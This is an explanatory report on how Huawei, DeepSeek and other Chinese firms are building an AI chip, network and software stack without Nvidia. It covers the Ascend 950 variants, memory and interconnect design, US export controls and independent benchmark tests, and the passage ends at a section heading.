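# Huawei, DeepSeek and China's effort to build AI without Nvidia

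## What it takes to build AI without Nvidia

Nvidia, an American chip designer, supplies the processors on which most of the world's large AI models are trained and run. Since 2019 the United States has increasingly restricted Chinese companies from buying such chips and the machines for making them. Chinese companies have responded by building replacements. The best known are the Ascend chips, designed by Huawei, a telecommunications equipment maker from Shenzhen. DeepSeek, an AI lab from Hangzhou, makes models and a growing share of the software for using Ascend chips effectively.

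In November 2026 several reports described Chinese firms speeding this work up, but the strength of their evidence varies. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026), published on 4 November, made the boldest claim, a second-hand account of DeepSeek's plan to make Huawei's newest chips the core hardware for training its next model. On 2 November, DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) relayed the Chinese chip designer Iluvatar CoreX's own benchmark results, in which its Tiangai 300 beat Nvidia's H200 on selected metrics. On 27 November, *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reported that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to a new model from the AI company SenseTime by the day of its release. This did happen,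 but adaptation only gets a model running on a chip. It doesn't show how fast the model runs there or whether anyone uses it that way, and the "9B" in this model's name suggests nine billion parameters, which is small.

In early December, AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reported, citing four unnamed people, that the three companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives. On 1 December, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, reported that DeepInfer on Ascend chips already handles large-scale user traffic. This is the only one of these items about daily use, though the information comes from DeepSeek. DeepInfer also runs on Nvidia's chips, so its release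 doesn't show that DeepSeek has stopped using them.

Huawei expects customers to use its systems widely for training in 2027, according to Reuters (2026) in *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools*. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan and Patel (2026) think DeepSeek will probably rely mainly on Huawei's stack in 2028 or even 2027. But the research group Epoch AI argued that China was not about to leap ahead of the West in computing power, and that DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu still relied primarily on Nvidia. In June, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* that Huawei and other local firms are overtaking Nvidia in the Chinese market. Both can be true because a company can buy mostly Huawei chips this year and still do most of its work on Nvidia chips that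 it bought earlier or rents abroad.

### The layers to replace

An AI service depends on a stack, which is all the layers between the chip factory and the model that answers users. Nvidia alone supplies its customers with the middle layers, while the Chinese stack involves more organizations.

| Layer and its job | With Nvidia | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and memory: make the compute dies and the fast memory beside them | TSMC in Taiwan; SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for memory | SMIC, a Shanghai contract chipmaker; memory that Huawei developed in-house |
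| Chip: does the arithmetic | Nvidia's GPUs | Huawei's Ascend; Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads, Biren, MetaX, Kunlunxin and others |
| Network: joins many chips into one machine | NVLink | Huawei's UnifiedBus; rival systems from ZTE, Alibaba Cloud and Sugon |
| Programming tools: turn a model's operations into instructions for the chip | CUDA | Huawei's CANN; TileLang, an open-source language that DeepSeek uses |
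| Serving and training software: schedules the work across chips | PyTorch, vLLM and others | DeepInfer; Huawei's MindSpore; PyTorch and vLLM with adapters for Ascend |
| Model | Most of the world's large models | DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, MiniMax, SenseTime and others |

The Chinese column in the table looks fuller than it is. Epoch AI says manufacturing is China's first bottleneck, because American controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive to produce chips in the quantities that large models need. Huawei has been working on this through its investment arm, Hubble, which holds minority stakes in dozens of Chinese component and material suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware.

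Doing without Nvidia is also a narrower goal than doing without foreign technology. PyTorch, the software in which most researchers write their models, and vLLM, a popular program for serving them, both began in the United States, but they are open source, so anyone may adapt them, as Huawei has. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) quotes a Huawei engineer on the plug-in mechanism that the company contributed to vLLM. Adapting these tools seems sensible, because a lab that can keep its familiar software has one less reason to stay with Nvidia.

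### What the chips have to do

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Running it mostly means multiplying these by other numbers and adding up the results. Most of the multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do them in parallel. Such a chip is called an accelerator. Nvidia's accelerators are called GPUs, and Huawei's are called NPUs.

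Accelerators do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, the model predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one), and the software calculates how to adjust every parameter to improve the prediction slightly. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. The long first stage, pre-training, uses huge amounts of general text, and shorter post-training stages refine the model. In inference, the finished model answers users and its parameters stay fixed. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, and the chips have to keep combining the adjustments they calculate, so thousands of them must work in step for weeks.

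Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the prompt, and the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on the one before.

An example with invented round numbers shows why this matters for hardware. Suppose a model has 30 billion parameters of one byte each, and runs on a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second and reads 3 terabytes a second from its memory. Every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so each token takes 60 billion operations, or 0.06 milliseconds. In decode for a single user, the chip also has to fetch all 30 gigabytes of parameters from memory for each token, which takes 10 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would gain almost nothing. Prefill is limited by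 arithmetic instead. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the chip fetches the parameters once, in the same 10 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes 600 milliseconds.

Operators reduce the problem by decoding for many users at once, so that one pass through the parameters yields a token for each of them. In the example, fetching and arithmetic would balance at around 170 users. The KV cache limits the benefit. To choose the next token, a model looks back at all the earlier ones, and recomputing its intermediate results for the whole text each time would be far too slow. The chip therefore stores those results, called keys and values, and reads them back at every step. The cache grows with the length of the text, and users with different texts mostly cannot share one. Long texts are now common. In the operating figures that Chu cites, inputs to DeepSeek's model averaged 98,000 tokens.

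This is why accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies placed right beside the compute die. It is also why a chip with mediocre arithmetic can still be decent for serving models. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* finds that Nvidia's advantage is greatest in training, where arithmetic dominates, and that Huawei is more competitive in inference limited by memory speed. Experience up to mid-2026 fits this pattern. In June, Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training. However, Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, found that a growing number of Chinese labs were trying earlier training phases on domestic chips.

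DeepSeek uses two design choices that change these sums. The first is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. DeepSeek's V3 model of 2024 has 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need any of the other experts. The whole model therefore has to stay in memory, spread over many chips, and every token has to travel over the network to whichever chips hold the right experts. Tech Buzz China considers Huawei's older 384-chip machine about the right size for serving a model as large as DeepSeek's V4, since eight-chip servers would have to keep passing data among themselves.

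The other choice is the number format. FP8 stores a number in 8 bits, enough for 256 values, and FP4 in 4 bits, enough for 16. Halving the bits halves the memory traffic and typically doubles the arithmetic speed, at lower precision, so a speed figure means little without its format. When Huawei exhibited 1,024 chips of its Atlas 950 system in Shanghai in 2026, it claimed 1 EFLOPS (10^18 operations a second) at FP8 and 2 EFLOPS at FP4 for the same hardware, according to Jiemian's *From chips to systems* (2026).

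### Why Nvidia was hard to leave

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls. It held that share partly because its chips were faster. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* cites Chinese reports that Huawei's Ascend 910C, on sale since early 2025, delivers roughly 60% of the inference performance of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

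A buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, but only if the links between them are fast. Nvidia had a long lead in such links with NVLink, its own connection between GPUs. Huawei responded by building a larger system. It has 384 chips and can deliver nearly double the processing throughput of Nvidia's, but uses more energy, according to Caixin Global (2025). Tom's Hardware puts the floor area, power supply and cooling that Huawei needs at about ten times Nvidia's.

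Software was probably the hardest part to replace. CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, works only with Nvidia's chips, and developers have been writing for it since 2007. ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* explains that CUDA's reach matters as much to its value as its performance does, because it comes with many libraries and fits closely with the common machine-learning frameworks.

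When a researcher calls an operation in a line of PyTorch, PyTorch looks up a kernel, a small program that carries out that operation on the accelerator. On an Nvidia GPU, a good kernel nearly always exists already. Another chip needs a different kernel, and if nobody has written one, or it is slow, the lab's own engineers must write it in software environments that Epoch AI describes as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". Few labs volunteer for this, so few people find the bugs, and the next lab runs into the same problems. One infrastructure engineer told the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) that fitting models closely to different chips greatly increases the workload (*DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉*, 2026). China's chipmakers also split the effort among themselves. Caixin Global reports that Huawei has built its own platform and opened its code, while rivals pursue compatibility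 with CUDA.

For a long time no Chinese lab had to build AI without Nvidia, because Nvidia kept selling chips in China. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia made about a million H20 chips in 2024 and that Chinese customers bought almost all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*.

### American controls from 2019 to 2025

The H20 existed only because of American rules, which Washington tightened step by step.

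- In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List. Suppliers of American technology have needed a licence to sell to the company ever since.
- In 2020 the department extended its reach to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools or software. TSMC, which had manufactured Huawei's most advanced chips, stopped supplying it that September.
- In October 2022 the controls widened from one company to the whole country. They covered AI chips above certain arithmetic and link speeds, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, as well as advanced chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800, that had slower links.
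- In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed test, which caught those versions too. Nvidia then designed the H20. It has roughly a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed and slightly faster memory, so it was a poor chip for training and a good one for decode.
- In December 2024 the department restricted sales of HBM to China, including HBM from South Korean factories. This went after memory speed, which the earlier chip rules had left alone.
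- In April 2025 Washington required licences for the H20 as well, and in July it relented. In December President Trump agreed to sales of the stronger H200.

The Associated Press reports that by the time of that last reprieve, Beijing had switched to encouraging the use of domestic chips. Huang has acknowledged that the United States lost its edge in this market while Chinese competitors became "giants". He has an obvious interest in looser rules, but the sequence fits the claim that the controls gave Chinese buyers a reason to put up with immature alternatives they had never had reason to choose on price or quality.

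### Huawei and DeepSeek

Huawei was already one of the world's largest makers of network equipment and phones when it announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. Two years later it lost TSMC as its manufacturer and had to find manufacturing in China. In September 2025 it laid out a roadmap. According to The Star's *Huawei bypasses Nvidia AI chips in touting key breakthrough for China* (2025), Huawei planned to release the Ascend 950PR and 950DT within the following year, with HBM it developed itself, then the Ascend 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028. The plan also included the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a machine of 8,192 chips. SuperPoD is Huawei's trade name for a supernode, a group of accelerators on a network so fast that software can treat them as one computer. Huawei covers the stack from chip to programming tools more fully than any other Chinese firm. It also trains models, under the name Pangu,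 but Shan and Patel do not count it among the frontier labs, and a chipmaker needs such a lab to prove that its chips can handle the most demanding work.

That lab is DeepSeek, founded in 2023 by Liang Wenfeng, who runs a quantitative hedge fund. It became famous when it released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Within a week its iPhone app had passed ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia had lost more than $600 billion in market value, as CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts. DeepSeek built its reputation on Nvidia hardware. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the version with the slowed links, and learned to work around the chips' limits. According to the investor Kai-Fu Lee, in an account repeated by 凤凰网, Huang once visited DeepSeek to put technical questions to its young engineers, and they suggested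 design changes to relieve a data-transfer bottleneck in Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek now applies the same skill to Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei announced support for DeepSeek's V4 on the Ascend 950 within hours of the model's release, as Chow and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post, and in September 2026 DeepSeek published the first of its own programming tools for the chips. Shan and Patel describe the relationship as a trade, because DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs and Huawei needs demanding users for its chips.

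## The Ascend 950 chip

Huawei's main AI chip of 2026 comes in two versions with the same compute dies but different memory. The Ascend 950PR is for prefill and recommendation (ranking the products, videos or advertisements that a website shows each user). The Ascend 950DT is for decode and training. TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026) reported the PR's debut on 20 March, in an accelerator card called the Atlas 350. Huawei had planned the DT for the fourth quarter, but in June TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026) relayed a plan to put it on Huawei's own cloud in August.

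Huawei Cloud then said it would start selling access to Ascend 950 clusters on 30 September in China and on 30 November in other countries, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Wang Tao, said in a keynote on 17 September that Ascend 950 supernodes were already in commercial use at scale. Wang did not say how many, but he said Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of the older 910C systems.

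### Why the dies got smaller

Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950 has two compute dies (single pieces of silicon) of about 400 mm² each. The 910C had two of about 665 mm² each, so the 950 has roughly 40% less compute silicon than its predecessor, while Nvidia was increasing the amount in each of its chips.

The likely reason is yield, the share of dies that work. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, but Huawei depends much more on SMIC for the 950, and SMIC's process is less mature. Defects occur roughly at random across a wafer, and a single one can ruin a die, so the chance that a die has none falls exponentially with its area. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of the dies for a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip worked, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect density. By the same formula, about 35% of 400 mm² dies would work and 18% of 665 mm² dies. More of the smaller dies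 also fit on a wafer, so Huawei would get over three times as many good dies per wafer, and about twice as much working silicon in total. The 70% is an assumption, and Huawei's real losses are probably lower because it can also sell dies with a few faulty cores.

*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes the Ascend 950 as two dies that share one memory, so a program can treat them as a single chip. Huawei's codename for the chip is David, presumably with Nvidia as Goliath.

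### Cube cores and Vector cores

The full design has 36 subsystems across the two dies, and each subsystem has one Cube core and two Vector cores. Cube cores multiply matrices (tables of numbers), which is most of the computation in a language model. Vector cores do the steps in between, such as normalizing results and converting number formats.

Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 351x*, a manual for programmers, gives their speeds. In one clock cycle, a Cube core multiplies two 16×16 matrices of 16-bit numbers. That takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so roughly 8,192 operations. A Vector core handles 256 bytes per cycle, which is 128 such numbers. The chip's headline speeds follow from the Cube cores. Thirty-six of them perform about 295,000 operations per cycle, and at around 1.7 billion cycles a second this comes to 0.5 PFLOPS with 16-bit numbers. The speed doubles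 to 1 PFLOPS at FP8 and doubles again to 2 at FP4. (Huawei's manual doesn't give the clock speed, which is simply the one that the headline figures imply.)

The two kinds of core constantly exchange results. When a model uses earlier text to process a token, for example, a Cube core computes a score for each earlier token, a Vector core turns the scores into weights, and a Cube core uses the weights in another multiplication. In the previous architecture, the cores exchanged data through the chip's main memory. The 950 has direct paths between their local buffers, which avoids some slow transfers through main memory.

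Programmers will probably notice the new Vector cores most. Earlier Ascend chips used only SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which one instruction processes a whole block of neighbouring numbers. SIMD needs little silicon, but the programmer has to arrange the data in neat blocks. The 950 adds SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), in which the programmer writes instructions for one small piece of work, called a thread, and the hardware runs many threads side by side, each with its own data addresses. CUDA also uses this model. Epoch AI notes that Huawei devoted die area to SIMT even while shrinking the dies. Programmers who think in threads no longer have to rethink everything for Ascend, though SIMT doesn't make CUDA programs run on it unchanged.

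Each Vector core holds up to 2,048 threads, and four schedulers switch among them so that some threads compute while others wait for memory. The threads share 128 KB of registers, the fastest storage on the chip. With the full 2,048 threads, each gets 16 registers, while 256 threads or fewer get 127 each. A kernel author therefore has to choose between more threads and more registers for each, a trade-off CUDA programmers already know.

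The chip also handles scattered data better. Xu (2025) said in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, the keynote that announced the chip, that Huawei had cut the smallest unit of memory access from 512 bytes to 128. If a recommendation system looks up a 128-byte entry in a large table, the older design fetches 512 bytes and discards three quarters of them.

Number formats may matter even more for DeepSeek. Its V4 model stores its experts in FP4 and its attention parameters in FP8, and the 910C had no native arithmetic for either format. The 950 supports both, as well as Huawei's own HiF8 format. Xu said HiF8 comes close to 16-bit precision at the speed of FP8, which would be attractive for training, but this is Huawei's own claim.

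Two smaller units handle supporting tasks for the main cores. ARM processor cores handle branching and scheduling decisions that would otherwise have to go back to the server's main processor. A communication engine moves data between chips and adds up results on the way, so the Cube and Vector cores can keep computing.

### The two versions

The table gives the makers' headline figures. The last column divides FP8 operations a second by bytes of memory traffic a second.

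| Chip | FP8, PFLOPS | FP4, PFLOPS | Memory | Memory speed | FP8 operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | none | none | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | – |
| Ascend 950PR | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 625 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 250 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2 | none | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | about 590 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | about 560 |

The PR has half the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, according to the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. This makes it worse for decode, but Huawei accepted that in exchange for cheaper memory, which Xu called more cost-effective than the HBM in other companies' leading chips.

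The products on sale also fall short of the headline figures. Huawei lists the PR with 32 or 28 working Cube cores out of 36. The Atlas 350 card uses the 28-core version, and TrendForce puts it at 1.56 PFLOPS at FP4, with 112 GB of memory at 1.4 TB/s. Huawei's specification sheet does list a DT with all 36 cores. But each cabinet of the Atlas 950 supernode holds 64 DTs, which Huawei rates at a combined 58.8 PFLOPS at FP8 and 114.1 at FP4, or about 0.92 and 1.78 per chip. Each chip has 96 GB of memory, a third less than the 144 GB announced. Huawei's figures for a smaller server, the Atlas 650E, work out to 0.80 PFLOPS per chip at FP8 and 1.56 at FP4, again with 96 GB. The memory speed is 4 TB/s in both, as announced.

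### Operations per byte

The DT has the same arithmetic speed as the PR and much faster memory, but the faster memory only helps with some tasks. As the table's last column shows, the PR can perform 625 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. If a task needs more operations than that for each byte, arithmetic speed is the limit and faster memory doesn't help. If it needs fewer, the arithmetic units wait for data. For the DT, the threshold is 250 operations per byte.

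At FP8, each byte fetched from memory holds one parameter, which the chip uses in two operations for every token it processes in the same pass. The PR needs about 313 tokens per pass to keep its arithmetic units busy, and the DT needs 125. Switching to FP4 doesn't change these numbers, because the chip computes twice as fast but also gets two parameters from each byte.

The table below uses the earlier example of a model with 30 billion one-byte parameters. The third row is for 60 users who each have a long text open with a 1 GB KV cache. These numbers are also invented.

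| Task | Arithmetic, either chip | Memory traffic, PR | Memory traffic, DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill of a 10,000-token prompt | 600 ms | 19 ms | 7.5 ms |
| Decode, one token for one user | 0.06 ms | 19 ms | 7.5 ms |
| Decode, one token for each of 60 users | 3.6 ms | 56 ms | 22.5 ms |

A chip can fetch data and compute at the same time, so the slower of the two roughly determines how long a task takes. Prefill takes 600 milliseconds on both chips, and the DT's expensive memory is mostly idle. In decode, the DT is 2.5 times as fast, exactly the ratio of the memory speeds. Serving 60 users together makes both chips much more efficient, but they must also read 60 caches, so memory speed still limits them. The parameters and 60 caches take up 90 GB, nearly all the memory of a 96 GB DT, while the 144 GB version would have room for over 110 users.

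The dividing lines are higher for a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek's V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts in a layer, so each expert processes an average of one token in 32. A system built from PRs therefore has to process about 10,000 tokens together to give each expert 313. A system built from DTs, which have a lower dividing line, needs about 4,000. Long prompts easily supply that many tokens, but in decode the operator needs thousands of simultaneous users.

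An operator can therefore run prefill on PRs and decode on DTs, provided the network can carry each request's KV cache from one to the other. Xu also expects prefill to grow, because AI agents must process ever longer texts before producing their first token.

Huawei chose the DT for training, which is heavy on arithmetic but, Xu said, also demands fast memory and fast links between chips. Several steps depend on fast memory. After each round of training, for example, the software reads and rewrites every parameter, along with several numbers related to it, while doing only a few operations per byte. A PR, with its slower memory, would take much longer on such steps.

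### Comparison with Nvidia's chips

At FP8, the DT has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The variant in Huawei's Atlas 950 cabinets has about 46% of the H100's speed. The DT's memory is about as fast as the H100's, or slightly faster. Epoch AI concludes from the chips' arithmetic speed that Huawei trails Nvidia by about four years.

The B300 better represents where Nvidia stood in 2026. It has 6.75 times the DT's arithmetic speed at FP4, but only twice its memory speed. Epoch AI attributes the arithmetic gap to factors including larger dies, denser transistors, higher power and the design of the matrix units. Nvidia built the B300 to be especially fast at FP4, so its lead is smaller at FP8, where it is about 4.5 times as fast as the DT.

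Price per unit of work may matter more to buyers than the speed of one chip. The DT has no authoritative price, so Epoch AI assumes that it costs $20,000 and that a B300 costs about $40,000.

| On Epoch AI's assumed prices | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| FP4 arithmetic per dollar | 0.10 TFLOPS | 0.34 TFLOPS |
| Memory speed per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s |

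On these numbers, the B300 gives about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the DT, and the two tie on memory speed per dollar. The memory result depends heavily on the guessed price of the DT. At $15,000 the DT would give a third more memory speed per dollar than the B300, and at $30,000 it would give a third less. The arithmetic result is less sensitive to the price, since the DT would have to cost less than $6,000 to match the B300. The calculation leaves out electricity, networking and software, as well as what a Chinese buyer would actually pay for a B300 given the export controls. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's more mature software to widen the gap in practice.

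The Nvidia chip most similar to the PR is the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell. It has the same 2 PFLOPS at FP4 and 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, according to Epoch AI, which thinks American labs may also be using it for prefill. If so, the idea behind the PR is useful even to companies that can get better memory.

Huawei prefers to compare the PR with the H20, Nvidia's chip for China. Zhang Dixuan, who heads Huawei's Ascend business, said that the Atlas 350's 1.56 PFLOPS at FP4 was about 2.8 times the H20's performance, according to TrendForce. The H20 doesn't support FP4, so the comparison isn't like for like, but the ratio at FP8 is similar, at about 2.7. The H20's memory runs at 4 TB/s, nearly three times the speed of the Atlas 350's, so the H20 should remain clearly better for decode. The Atlas 350 also uses 600 watts, about one and a half times as much as the H20.

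In December 2026 the Chinese AI company MiniMax made a much bolder comparison, saying that its M4 model produced 1,589 tokens a second per chip on the 950DT, matching rival models on Nvidia's GB300 systems, which use the B300 (Downing 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). But these are different models, and the result could owe as much to M4's design as to Huawei's hardware. A model that reads fewer parameters and a smaller cache for each token will decode faster on any chip. It is still plausible that the 950DT does well in decode, where its deficit in memory speed is only a factor of two. M4 also moves part of its KV cache to solid-state drives to get around the limits of the chip's memory.

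### SemiAnalysis's tests

Most of the figures so far come from Huawei. Shan and Patel tested a 950PR themselves and published the results in October 2026. Their chip had 28 Cube cores, 56 Vector cores and 128 GiB of memory. The monitoring tool showed it drawing 203 watts with no program running, about a third of the Atlas 350's full power.

The main method was a pointer chase, which measures latency, the time a single read takes. The tester fills a stretch of memory so that each location contains the address of the next one to read. The chip cannot start a read until the previous one has finished, so it cannot hide delays by fetching ahead. Dividing the total time by the number of reads gives the latency.

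Shan and Patel ran many copies of this program at once. Latency stayed near 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 copies, rose to 182 with 56, and jumped to 391 with 64. The gradual rise probably comes from copies interfering with each other. The jump is consistent with 56 copies occupying all 56 Vector cores while the other eight wait for a second round. Each launch read only 16 KiB of data, which easily fits in the chip's cache, so these times are probably a poor measure of its main memory's latency.

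A kernel that divides its work into 64 equal parts suits a PR with 32 Cube cores, which has 64 Vector cores. The 28-core version has only an eighth fewer cores, but the same kernel needs two rounds on it and could take about twice as long. To get full speed, engineers have to tune kernels for their variant of the chip.

In a second test, they ran the pointer chase through a 128 MiB chain on every core separately and recorded how long each core took to read from the same addresses. When they compared the timing patterns pair by pair, the cores fell into two groups that matched the two dies. Software may treat the memory as one, but a core's distance from the data still affects how long a read takes.

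Shan and Patel also timed one Vector core while another core was busy, either with memory traffic or with work that stayed inside that core's own registers. If the first core slowed down, the two were probably sharing hardware. This let them work out which subsystems belong together, and confirmed that each subsystem has one Cube core and two Vector cores, as Huawei's manual describes. These tests are good evidence about how the chip is organized, but they don't establish how fast it runs a real model.

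Shan and Patel also found many variants of the PR and DT, with different core counts, cache sizes and memory capacities. Some may exist only for testing or in simulation. They attribute the rest to sorting by quality, or "binning". Only some compute dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, and the others have defects, run too slowly or use too much power. Nvidia sorts only its compute dies, but Huawei sorts both and pairs weaker memory with weaker compute, so it can sell parts it would otherwise scrap. The Atlas 350 looks like an example. Its memory capacity and memory speed are both exactly seven eighths of the PR's headline figures, as one would expect if Huawei had switched off one of eight equal sections. Huawei did something similar with the older 910B, which had at least four variants.

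### Is the PR's memory really HBM?

Huawei calls the PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and the DT's HiZQ 2.0, and Xu described both as Huawei's own HBM. Epoch AI accepts this for the DT but thinks the PR probably uses something closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones and laptops. The difference matters mainly for production, because HBM is scarce in China and Huawei can make far more chips if the PR doesn't need it.

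Epoch AI's main argument is about supply. When the PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produced large amounts of LPDDR but too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips. Epoch AI also cites a purported photograph of the PR, in which the large modules that seem to be memory sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM, which needs thousands of very short connections. The PR's low memory speed is also consistent with LPDDR, since the 910C's HBM had the same capacity and was twice as fast.

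On the other side, Shan and Patel list their test chip as having 128 GiB of HBM, and the chip's monitoring tool also labels the memory as HBM. The label is weak evidence because Huawei's tool used it for earlier Ascend chips, and the company would be unlikely to change it for memory it markets as HBM. Shan and Patel's remark that Ascend 950 variants differ in the height of their HBM stacks is stronger evidence, because stacking distinguishes HBM from ordinary memory. But the remark covers the PR and DT together, so it may be based only on the DT.

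The speed alone can't settle the question, because either type of memory could reach 1.6 TB/s. Four older HBM stacks would do so at 400 GB/s each, and so would fast LPDDR if Huawei connected it with more than 1,300 data wires, which is a lot but not impossible. Epoch AI's supply argument seems the strongest evidence on either side, though it is indirect, and nobody has published a teardown of the PR that identifies its memory. Epoch AI also allows that CXMT may have designed a custom or hybrid memory for Huawei that follows no industry standard, in which case the disagreement would be partly about what to call it.

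## The Atlas 950 supernode

Huawei's individual chips can't match Nvidia's while the company lacks access to the most advanced factories. Xu said this is why Huawei seeks breakthroughs in connecting chips, and that this work began in 2019. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is its most ambitious attempt so far. Huawei announced it with up to 8,192 chips, but the version it has shown and put on sale has 1,024.

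### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei launched its first big supernode, the Atlas 900 A3, in March 2025. It is better known as CloudMatrix 384, the name of the cloud service that runs on it. The machine connects 384 of the older Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical fibre between racks. Huawei's paper *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes the hardware as fully peer-to-peer, so the chips exchange data directly instead of going through a server's main processor.

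The Atlas 950's network is non-blocking, which means every chip can send data at full speed at the same time, to any partner. The switches, which forward data from one link to another, have enough capacity for all of them. Epoch AI gives the speed as 400 GB/s per chip. Nvidia's NVL72 is also non-blocking, with 900 GB/s per chip, but it has only 72 GPUs in a single rack.

CloudMatrix 384 has been in use longer than any other Huawei supernode. Xu counted more than 300 installations in September 2025, and 李 (2026) reported more than 750 by July 2026 in *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”*. By September 2026 there were over 1,000.

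A non-blocking network gets expensive as it grows. One layer of switches has a limited number of ports, so a larger machine needs a second layer and then a third, each with as much total capacity as the layer below it. The long cables between layers need optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei engineers, estimates that such a network would take 67% of the hardware budget for a machine of about 8,000 chips. The paper's alternative design cuts this to 20% by not being non-blocking. Epoch AI describes the Atlas 950 as following this design.

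### One protocol for every link

A conventional AI cluster uses several kinds of link. PCIe connects the accelerators to the server's main processor, NVLink connects Nvidia's GPUs to one another, and InfiniBand or Ethernet connects the servers. Where two kinds meet, the hardware has to convert data between protocols. Huawei's UnifiedBus, or Lingqu in Chinese, replaces all these links inside a supernode. The company puts the same kind of controller on its accelerators, processors and switches, so engineers can decide how many of a chip's links go to other accelerators and how many to processors or memory.

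UnifiedBus also gives the memory of the whole machine one set of addresses. A program can read a number from a chip in another cabinet with the same load instruction it uses for local memory. On a conventional network, software has to pack the data into a message, send it and unpack it at the other end. UnifiedBus supports this method too, for large transfers that run while the chip computes.

Under the definition in a July 2026 white paper by 38 Chinese organizations, shared addressing distinguishes a supernode from a group of servers on a fast network (summarized in 陈, 2026, *一文看懂昇腾超节点*). Huawei gives the address space of its 1,024-chip system as 256 TB. This is probably the limit on what the system can address, not the amount of memory installed, because it is exactly the range of a 48-bit address. The chips hold about 98 TB in total, at 96 GB each.

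Remote memory may look local to a programmer, but it's much slower. Huawei says a round trip between chips takes 3 microseconds on the machine it exhibited, while Shan and Patel measured 134 nanoseconds for a read from a 950PR's own cache. Some of the delay between chips is unavoidable because light needs about 5 nanoseconds to cross a metre of fibre. Over 200 metres, which Xu gives as the range of Huawei's links, a round trip takes about 2 microseconds for the light alone.

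Huawei's comparison with older networks is more favourable. The time chips take to exchange many small packets of 1 KB, as they do in a mixture-of-experts model, fell from 70 microseconds to 8.6, according to 智东西's *打破“算力存储通信”三堵墙，昇腾超节点给出十万亿大模型训推“最优解”* (2026). The article is promotional and doesn't describe the test in enough detail to repeat it, though one would expect removing the packing and conversion steps to bring this sort of improvement.

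### The route of a message

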